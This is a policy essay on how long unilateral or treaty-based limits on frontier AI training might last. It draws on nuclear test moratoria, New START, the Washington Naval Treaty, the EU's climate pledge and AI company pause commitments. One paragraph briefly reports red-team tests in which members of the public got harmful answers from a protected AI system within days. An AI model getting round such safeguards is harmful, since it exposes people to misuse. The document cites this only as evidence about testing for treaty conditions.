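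A country that leads in AI can limit its losses by slowing down in small steps. If it slows by 10% for three months while its rival continues as before, it loses 0.3 months of its lead, or about nine days. With a complete halt over the same period, it would lose three months, which is half of a six-month lead. If the rival responds to the 10% step with one of its own, the leader can move to 20%, and if not, the leader can return to full speed or try a different kind of step.

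The two governments also need to agree on what counts as an equal step. America has roughly ten times as much computing power as China, so if each country idles 10% of its chips, America gives up ten times as many. If each idles 50,000 chips, China gives up a much larger share. Equal percentages would be easier to defend because they would roughly preserve the balance between the two countries.

Verification is harder than it was for Kennedy, because nobody can see from outside that a laboratory has slowed its research by 10%. Early steps should therefore be visible. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to be able to identify data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, partly by their electrical substations and waste heat. A country could publish a list of such sites for its rival to check against the rival's own satellite images. It could then shut one site down and invite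 inspectors to see the idle chips.

### The European Union's pledge for 2020

In 2007 the European Union promised unconditionally to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20% below their 1990 level by 2020. It promised to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately", according to a statement in the records of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2007).

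The Copenhagen summit of 2009 produced no binding agreement, although countries responsible for some 80% of emissions made pledges. The EU could perhaps have called these pledges comparable and adequate, since it had not defined either term numerically. But in May 2010 the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) stated that the conditions were "clearly not met", and the EU kept its 20% target.

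Both targets had become much cheaper by then, largely because a recession had cut emissions to about 14% below the 1990 level.

| Target for 2020 | Cost in 2020, as estimated in 2008 | Cost in 2020, as estimated in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% cut, unconditional | at least €70 billion | €48 billion |
| 30% cut, conditional | — | €81 billion |

The EU could therefore have made the 30% cut for only €11 billion more than it had once expected to pay for 20%. Some of the benefits, such as cutting oil and gas imports by about €40 billion in 2020, did not depend on what other countries did. Keeping the condition left the EU something to bargain with, but it also gave European governments a reason not to make a larger cut that might have been worth making anyway.

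There is little sign that the offer influenced other countries. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012) calculated that a cut by any major emitter makes cuts cheaper for the others and so widens the range of possible agreements, but the savings seemed too small to change other countries' policies much.

Making national measures conditional on what other countries do may do more to reassure voters at home that the burden is fair than to persuade anyone abroad. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports surveys of more than 10,000 people in ten high-emitting countries, who were told about hypothetical foreign climate pledges. A foreign pledge made them want larger emissions cuts at home only if it was unconditional and went further than they already wanted, and even then the effect was slight.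 When they judged their own country's pledges, people in most of the countries wanted conditions only on the last part of an already ambitious pledge.

A laboratory experiment offers somewhat more support for conditional promises. In *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (2018), one leader and three followers chose how much to contribute to a common fund. A conditional promise by the leader could raise contributions if it was credible and made a large difference to the followers, but only if the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts. The United States would probably fail that last requirement if it offered China a shared halt while keeping all its chip controls.

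The structure of the EU's climate pledge is useful here, although the analogy is imperfect. When Copenhagen failed, the EU lost the extra ten points but kept the 20% it had already decided on. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that Europe avoids does some good, whereas a country that restrains its AI developers gains only a delay if its rival builds superintelligence anyway.

An AI equivalent might be a national ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, which would fall to 10^24 FLOP once the rival accepted the same limit and inspections to verify it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed under 10^26 FLOP, according to Anthropic's disclosure that December, so the leader would probably give up fairly little by keeping the looser ceiling unilaterally. For the same reason, that ceiling would not restrain much at first, and the regulator would have to lower it regularly as training methods improved.

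### What can apply before a treaty is in force

Governments that have signed a treaty can rely on more than national measures before it enters into force. Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification to refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has already consented to be bound has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this "is not unduly delayed".

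This is much less than a duty to follow the treaty. Building a superintelligence would plainly defeat the purpose of a treaty against it, but a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the ceiling in the MIRI draft, probably would not, since developers have already trained many larger models. Negotiators can reduce the doubt by listing in the treaty the acts they would regard as defeating its purpose and saying how long a delay is undue.

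A signatory can also end the duty by declaring in a letter that it will not join the treaty, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed. The article does not apply to talks that stall before anyone signs. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention itself, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 25 goes further by letting states apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. An AI treaty could apply the compute ceiling and the inspections from the day of signature, and set up the permanent institutions only once enough countries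 had ratified it.

A state can normally end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. That rule applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so negotiators can require a notice period. Each government would also need power under its own law to enforce the limits on its companies from the first day. In the United States, this could mean asking Congress for a statute before the Senate approves the treaty.

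### The test-ban treaty's monitoring system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that much of a treaty can work without being in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty needs ratification by 44 specific states to enter into force, and nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

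The signatories did not wait for them. In November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, they set up a Preparatory Commission to build the monitoring network that the treaty would need. Its stations detect explosions underground, underwater and in the atmosphere, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts the commission's total budget since 1997 at about $3.1 billion. Signatories already receive the data, although the network is officially still being prepared for the treaty to take effect.

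The commission can't send inspectors, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. This became a serious gap in 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the monitoring data are inconclusive, and nobody can demand a site visit to settle the matter. Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response to such accusations. In 2005, campaigners proposed voluntary transparency measures at test sites, but some states dismissed the idea as premature.

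An AI treaty without inspections would leave a larger gap than a nuclear test ban without them. A seismic station can detect an explosion in another country, but a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether its chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. Negotiators should therefore have inspections apply provisionally, even if other parts of the treaty have to wait. Even earlier, while talks on the limits continued, willing countries could set up a preparatory body to collect chip sales records and test inspection methods at sites that volunteer.

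### A sample sorting

The table applies these arguments to a leading country that takes the risk seriously but would not accept a strict halt alone for long.

| Measure | Keep during a stall without reciprocity | Offer if the rival acts too |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Yes, in full | Joint standards against theft by criminals and terrorists |
| Incident reporting | Yes, in confidence to the government | Prompt alerts about serious incidents, matched case by case |
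| Chip registration | Yes, for all large domestic clusters | Exchange of site lists, then inspections |
| Outside testing | Yes, by domestic evaluators | Shared methods, then foreign observers |
| Training cap | Only a loose ceiling, lowered regularly | Matching reductions towards the treaty limit |
| Limits on publishing training methods | Yes | Private exchanges needed for verification |
| Ban on research towards superintelligence | Only until the review that follows a missed deadline | A joint ban, with inspections and interviews of researchers |

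Other governments would sort the last three rows differently. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% would keep the strict cap and the research ban even if other countries didn't reciprocate, while one that puts it at 5% might drop even the loose ceiling. A country that is behind in AI has less reason to restrict publication, since it has fewer methods worth hiding and its researchers benefit from open exchange.

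The case for the measures in the first four rows depends much less on how large anyone thinks the risk is, so these measures are the easiest to agree on before talks begin. A legislature can protect them by giving each its own clause and condition. A later government could then lift the training cap without also repealing the chip register, which it would need if talks resumed.

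## Estimating how long countries would keep unreciprocated limits

A legislature can vote to keep a training cap without reciprocity, but it can't stop a later legislature from repealing the cap. *A Narrow Path* requires its national limits to hold for 20 years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research at once and negotiate. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he wants the United States to resume research as slowly as it can without losing.

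No country has halted AI development, so evidence on how long a halt might last has to come from other fields. Weapons testing is a reasonable source because several governments have given up tests their armed forces wanted, often before any treaty required it, and it is usually easy to date when they resumed.

### Four restraints on weapons testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped nuclear testing by early November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing again. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. None of the other three tested again until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed during the Berlin crisis, a day or two after announcing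 that it would. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, so it had clearly been preparing for some time. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test.

In August 1985 the Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev extended the halt several times and invited the United States to join, but the Reagan administration refused and conducted more than 20 tests during it. In December 1986 the Soviet government warned that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February.

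The American moratorium on nuclear testing that began in 1992 has lasted much longer. The Senate voted for it by 68 to 26 that August, according to *Nuclear Testing Ban*, by the campaign group LCV. The provision halted tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 for safety and reliability over three and a quarter years, and banned underground tests after 30 September 1996. The United States conducted its last test nine days before the provision became law, so it used none of the 15.

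In LCV's summary of the Senate version, the ban would end if the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose successor to the Soviet Union, tested after that date. The enacted text, reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), refers instead to a test by "a foreign state". India and Pakistan, neither of them a main nuclear rival of the United States, tested in May 1998, so the prohibition lifted by its own terms after less than 20 months. The United States did not test then, or after the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, or after North Korea's first test in 2006. The moratorium has therefore depended, for most of its existence, on presidents choosing not to test.

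President Trump put that choice in doubt in October 2025, when he instructed the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of rival powers. The order was unclear because the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and it does so all the time without nuclear explosions (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. Eleven months later, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada in a test meant to improve the detection of other countries' nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). In October 2026 the Arms Control Association still described American nuclear testing as a threat that Trump had yet to carry out.

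The fourth restraint is the United States' pledge, made in April 2022, not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, which leave debris in orbit for years. More than 35 countries had made the same promise by 2024, but Russia and China had not. The United States kept the pledge for at least the 33 months that remained of the Biden administration. A later president could drop it without telling anyone, and only a test would reveal the change.

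| Restraint | How long it lasted | Did others match it? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | 34 months | Yes, except France | Soviet tests during the Berlin crisis |
| Soviet nuclear test moratorium, 1985–87 | 19 months | No | Continued American testing |
| American nuclear test moratorium, since 1992 | 34 years so far | Russia and Britain early on, France and China from 1996 | Still holding |
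| American anti-satellite pledge, since 2022 | At least 33 months | Many allies, but not Russia or China | No known end |

### How much four cases can tell

If every restraint faced the same constant risk of ending, the best estimate of that risk would be the number of endings divided by the total years of restraint. Two endings in about 41 years of restraint is just under 5% a year, which would give a restraint a 38% chance of lasting 20 years.

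One moratorium supplies 34 of those 41 years. Excluding it leaves two endings in about seven years, which raises the estimated yearly risk of ending to about 24% and lowers the chance of lasting 20 years to 0.4%.

The choice of cases matters just as much. France suspended nuclear tests in April 1992 and resumed them in September 1995. Adding that moratorium to the original four cases lowers the 20-year figure from 38% to 26%. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, and the United States has never revived the programme, even though the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own. Adding that case to the original four instead raises the figure to 67%. Someone could therefore get the answer they want by choosing which cases to include, and people tend to remember the restraints that either lasted for decades or ended dramatically.

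The differences between the cases matter more than their number. When the United States stopped testing, it had carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports experts' view that if it resumed, other countries would too, and would get a chance to catch up. A test ban therefore helps preserve the American lead in nuclear knowledge, while a unilateral halt in AI development would use up its lead in AI. The 34-year moratorium is much better evidence about measures a country would want to keep anyway, such as securing model weights, than about a strict training cap.

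For the cap, the Soviet moratorium of 1985 is the closest match in the table. A superpower stopped testing while its main rival continued, and the halt lasted 19 months. This is only one case, and Gorbachev may have been unusually patient. The Soviet Union was also giving up less than a country leading in AI would, because it already had a working arsenal and lost little military power by waiting.

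### What happened to AI companies' promises

AI companies have already had to decide whether to keep promises that their competitors did not match. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company kept the commitment when it revised the policy in October 2024, then dropped it in February 2026, after 29 months.

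Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, because it expected that keeping the promise would become a disadvantage. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

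The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or that dramatically speed up AI progress:

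- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

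The first promise lasts no longer than Anthropic's lead, and the second depends on others doing the same. Neither applies in a close race where some competitors are careless, when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most. In the policy, Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. An insider's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider such commitments worthless. A country deciding whether to rely on a rival's pledge faces a similar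 risk, because the rival's officials may describe the pledge as binding in private while its text leaves them free to end it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This clause is better than none, since it limits how far the safeguards can fall. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and if several companies adopted the same clause, they could all loosen their policies at once in response to one careless release.

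Anthropic has paused even after dropping its promise to do so. In June 2026 the company called for a way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself too quickly, but warned that slowing down alone could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). On 30 November it announced that it would slow down alone, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

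Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether any other company would also delay a model. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese laboratories, and Anthropic's lead over its American competitors is probably shorter. If no other company has followed by January, Anthropic's decision about extending the delay will be a small but useful test of how long a company will hold back when its competitors do not.

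### Europe's postponed rules

A law can also weaken before it takes effect. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. Many of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

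The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the necessary tools were not ready. Technical standards were late, and several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would therefore have faced higher costs than legislators had expected. The Commission presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify regulation and make European business more competitive.

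The postponement is relevant even though these rules are not a halt and the EU did not repeal them, because a compute cap also depends on unfinished work, such as developing methods for counting operations and hiring staff to inspect data centres. If that work ran late, opponents could object that the regulator was not ready, and they might be right. They would not need to argue that superintelligence was safe. A legislature can make that objection harder to raise by starting with a crude limit that needs no new standard, such as a ban on training runs above a set number of chips, and letting the regulator refine it later.

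### Pressures that build up during a halt

**Elections** can replace the leaders who made a promise. President Mitterrand began France's moratorium on nuclear tests, and his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced its end within about a month of taking office. Voters can also elect a government that wants stricter limits, but opponents of the limits need to win only one election to end them.

**Lost revenue** would be small at first, because a halt on training leaves companies free to sell existing models. It would grow as foreign competitors released better products. Investors would add to the pressure to end the halt. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its stock market debut in November 2026, less than two weeks before it announced its delay, and its new shareholders presumably bought shares expecting growth.

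**Military demand** can return after decades. *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, urged the United States to resume nuclear testing to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack. American presidents have found such demands easier to resist because weapons scientists have substitutes for testing. A company is building a fusion plant in New Mexico that should subject weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026). There is no comparable way to get the benefits of a more capable AI model without building one. Exempting narrow military systems from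 a halt would relieve some of the pressure, but officers would still ask for any capability a rival had.

**A rival's visible progress** is probably the most dangerous of these pressures for an AI halt, because it makes the others worse. The Soviet Union ended its 1985 moratorium on nuclear tests because the United States kept testing, even though the American tests did little to change the balance of power. A Chinese model that beat the best American ones would attract far more attention, since anyone could try it. If the six-month estimate of the American lead is right, such a model could appear in the first year of an unreciprocated American halt.

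### Statutes, executive orders and pledges

The legal form of a limit determines how many people must agree to end it. To repeal an American statute, a president needs majorities in both houses of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate. An executive order lasts only as long as the president wants. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. A company's board can end a voluntary pledge just as quickly. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy after consulting a trust set up to protect its mission, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026.

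The difference between an executive order and a statute compounds with each election. Twenty years include five presidential elections. Suppose that each has a 40% chance of producing a president who wants to end the limits, and that such a president could get a repeal through Congress one time in three. Under those assumptions, an executive order would have an 8% chance of surviving all five elections, and a statute would have a 49% chance.

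Those figures somewhat overstate the statute's durability, because a government can leave a law in place and stop applying it. Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business by January 2025 or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump still told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the delay several times that year. A president who disliked a compute cap could do the same, or appoint a regulator who approved every exception.

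Pledges can weaken in less visible ways. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of the point at which AI is dramatically accelerating AI research, a threshold that determines when some of the company's promises to delay apply. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up the work but the overall pace of progress stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing down. The new definition may well be more sensible, but such a change can narrow a promise without anyone revoking it. A statute should therefore define its limits in its own text and allow the regulator to tighten them but not loosen them.

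### The odds of lasting 20 years

If a measure has the same chance h of ending each year, its chance of lasting t years is

(1 − h)^t.

If a country has a 5% chance each year of dropping its limits, they have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. A yearly risk of about 3.4% gives an even chance. If two countries with the same yearly risk must both keep their limits, and each decides independently, the chance that both last is the square of the chance for one.

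| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 20 years | Two countries both last 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 92% | 71% | 50% |
| 3.4% | 84% | 50% | 25% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 13% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 33% | 1.2% | less than 0.1% |

The annual risk that a country abandons its limit is unlikely to stay constant. It might fall as people get used to the limit and officials build careers around it, which seems to have happened with nuclear testing. For an unreciprocated AI halt, the risk would more likely rise as the rival caught up and cheaper training methods let more developers build the banned systems. If it started at 2% and rose by one percentage point a year, the halt would have an 81% chance of lasting five years but only an 8% chance of lasting 20.

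Planners could reasonably assume that a strict, unreciprocated training cap would last between one and three years. The Soviet nuclear test moratorium of 1985 lasted 19 months and Anthropic's pause commitment lasted 29, and an unmatched AI cap would require a greater sacrifice than either. If the cap had a 20% chance of ending each year, it would have an even chance of lasting about three years, and the 20% figure may be optimistic. After a very alarming accident, a frightened public might support a halt for much longer. Security rules and chip registration could last for decades, because a government would lose little by keeping them.

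Reciprocity removes one reason for a country to abandon its limits, but it also lets either government end the arrangement, so a shared halt may not last longer than one country's limits on their own. If each country's yearly risk of abandoning its limits stayed at 5%, a shared halt would have only a 13% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 36% for one country's limits alone. The 13% figure would be somewhat higher if the same events tended to affect both countries at once. A shared halt would be more likely to last if reciprocity cut each country's yearly risk to below about 2.5%. At 2% each, it would have a 45% chance of lasting 20 years.

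## Setting an expiry date and rules for renewal

Legislators or treaty negotiators who expect support for a halt to fade can decide in advance how the halt will end. They can set an expiry date, leave the limits in force until someone repeals them, or require proof of safety before lifting them. During a stall, the length of the term matters less than the default, which is what happens to the limits if the term runs out and the parties cannot agree.

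### Four designs and their defaults

The MIRI draft treaty has no end date. Its members would meet every three years after it entered into force to review how well it was working. Scher and colleagues chose three years because AI changes quickly, and they think the interval may need to be shorter. Amendments require consensus in the Executive Council, so at first the United States and China would both have to agree, and the limits would continue if they didn't.

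The draft's technical body can revise thresholds between conferences, subject to the Council's veto, and it would probably need to. If the restrictions on research failed and training efficiency rose sixfold a year, a fixed ceiling would be 216 times too loose by the first conference.

Under a fixed term, by contrast, the limits end on a set date unless the parties decide to renew them. A third design renews the term automatically unless a party objects, which keeps a treaty from lapsing through neglect but lets a single member end it.

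The fourth design ties the end of the limits to a relaxation condition, a test that developers or governments must meet before the limits rise. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse, but don't specify the details. If the parties disagree about whether a condition has been met, the limits stay in place unless the treaty lets a third party decide.

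| Design | Example | Default if the parties cannot agree | Who gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, with reviews | MIRI draft | Limits continue | Whoever wants the halt to last |
| Fixed term | New START | Limits end | Whoever wants to resume |
| Renewal unless a party objects | Washington Naval Treaty | Limits end for everyone after a notice period | Whoever wants to resume, after a delay |
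| Relaxation condition | None among major arms treaties | Limits continue | Whoever wants the halt to last |

Whether a treaty lapses or continues by default affects the bargaining even when everyone wants to renew it. Suppose a two-year extension of an expiring treaty is worth 10 to the United States and 2 to China. China loses less if the treaty lapses, so it can ask for something in return for renewing. If they split the total gain equally, the United States makes concessions worth 4, perhaps looser chip controls, and each country ends up with 6. If the limits had continued by default, China could not have asked for concessions in exchange for an extension.

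### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size, guns and total tonnage of their largest warships. Under Article XXIII, the treaty would last until 31 December 1936 and then continue until any member ended it for all five by giving two years' notice. Members had to hold a conference within a year of any notice. They also had to hold one about eight years after the treaty took effect to consider new technology.

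Japan gave notice in late December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the first possible date. Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected it. The five countries met in London a year later to negotiate a replacement, but Japan walked out in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France then signed a weaker treaty, which limited the size of new ships but no longer their total tonnage. Two years of warning had not been enough to save the original limits.

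Shipyards also knew from the expiry date when they could start building. A second agreement, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* of 1930, had stopped most construction of new battleships from 1931 to 1936. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the ban. That November, after about three years of design work, Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was almost twice as heavy as the 1922 treaty had allowed. The limits did not prohibit design work, and much of this preparation took place while they were in force.

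### New START after February 2026

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Article XIV of the *New START Treaty* set a term of ten years and allowed the two governments to extend it by up to five if both agreed. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011. The governments agreed to the full five-year extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty allowed only one extension, as CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* notes, so keeping the limits after 5 February 2026 would take a new agreement.

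The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, though the limits stayed in force for years afterward. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. The United States still concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above them in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The United States wanted a new treaty that would also cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China refused to take part, and New START expired.

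Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. American and Russian negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal six-month extension in Abu Dhabi, but the Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). The American under secretary for arms control pointed out that the United States could deploy warheads from its reserve if the president ordered it.

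Neither country seems to have rushed to do so. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the United States had not announced any increase in warheads, but accused it of being ready to add them quickly, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). Nothing has replaced the treaty either. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

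Countries can therefore keep observing a limit informally for a while after it expires. That is mildly encouraging for a halt, but the incentives differ. Each country can already destroy the other, so a few hundred extra warheads would gain it little, whereas being the first to build superintelligence might gain a country a great deal. Both countries also kept the means to expand their arsenals, and FAS's *The Aftermath* warns that, without an agreement, each will probably plan for the worst about the other's. Data centres allowed to run existing models during a halt are a similar reserve, because their owners could switch many of the chips to training soon after the limits ended.

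The American government said it let New START expire to get a better treaty. Gatilov claimed that it wanted the freedom to deploy more warheads. Because the treaty had a fixed term, its limits lapsed whichever of them was right. If the limits had continued until a replacement took effect, the United States could have pursued a better treaty without losing the existing one, but it would have had to withdraw openly to deploy more warheads than the limits allowed.

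### Finke's criteria and ratings

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is the fullest study of how an AI halt might end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement to cap training compute, and that no signatory has the technical means to shut down another's data centres. Countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear, biological and naval arms, the climate and the ozone layer. None stated criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit rules deal with a country that wants to leave before then. (The survey puts Japan's notice in the naval case at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was less than 13 years old at the time.)

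Finke then judges possible conditions by four criteria, in descending order of importance:

1. **Accuracy:** whether the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a country can still get out if it changes its mind about the risks.
3. **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
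4. **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The ratings for seven types of condition are as follows.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
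| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It is the only type with a high rating for accuracy, but Finke considers measuring it an open problem. A council of experts might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits, though governments could reject its judgement. Researchers might instead have to prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements, or fully explain its outputs in terms humans can understand.

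A practical test of resistance to misuse would be easier to run, but a vulnerable system could also pass it more easily. In one test that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none got it to answer all ten test questions. When the system's developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Treaty members who relied on the first test might have raised the treaty's limit a week before the second showed that this was a mistake.

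The rating for an absence of incidents looks too high. If the four criteria get weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and high, medium and low ratings score 3, 2 and 1, this condition gets 21 points out of 30, second only to preparedness with 23. A fixed time limit gets 19. But a halt keeps the most dangerous systems from being built, so a few years without incidents would be weak evidence of what those systems would do. Finke makes the same objection, and adds that someone who wanted to keep the halt could stage an incident.

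A global AI project, in which countries develop AI together under agreed restrictions, has a different weakness. If the treaty requires a particular country to join before the limits can rise, that country can keep the limits in place by staying out.

The last type is modeled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed on what to ban. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would impose the limits at the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

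### Who gains from refusing to agree

Finke's recommendation combines this last type with a fixed term. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties had not accepted any conditions by the end of the five years, they could agree to extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. A country could also withdraw early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

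If the parties agreed on neither an extension nor termination, the agreement would presumably lapse, since Finke says it "should end after 5 years". A government that wanted to resume development could then reject every proposed condition as too strict and wait for the agreement to expire. A more cautious government would have to accept conditions it considered too weak, because the alternative would be no limits.

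The number of signatories makes this worse. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33. If each independently had a 2% chance of refusing an extension, there would be a 51% chance that all of them agreed. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide for everyone if unanimity seemed too unlikely. This would remove many possible vetoes, but the group would almost certainly include the United States and China, whose refusals matter most.

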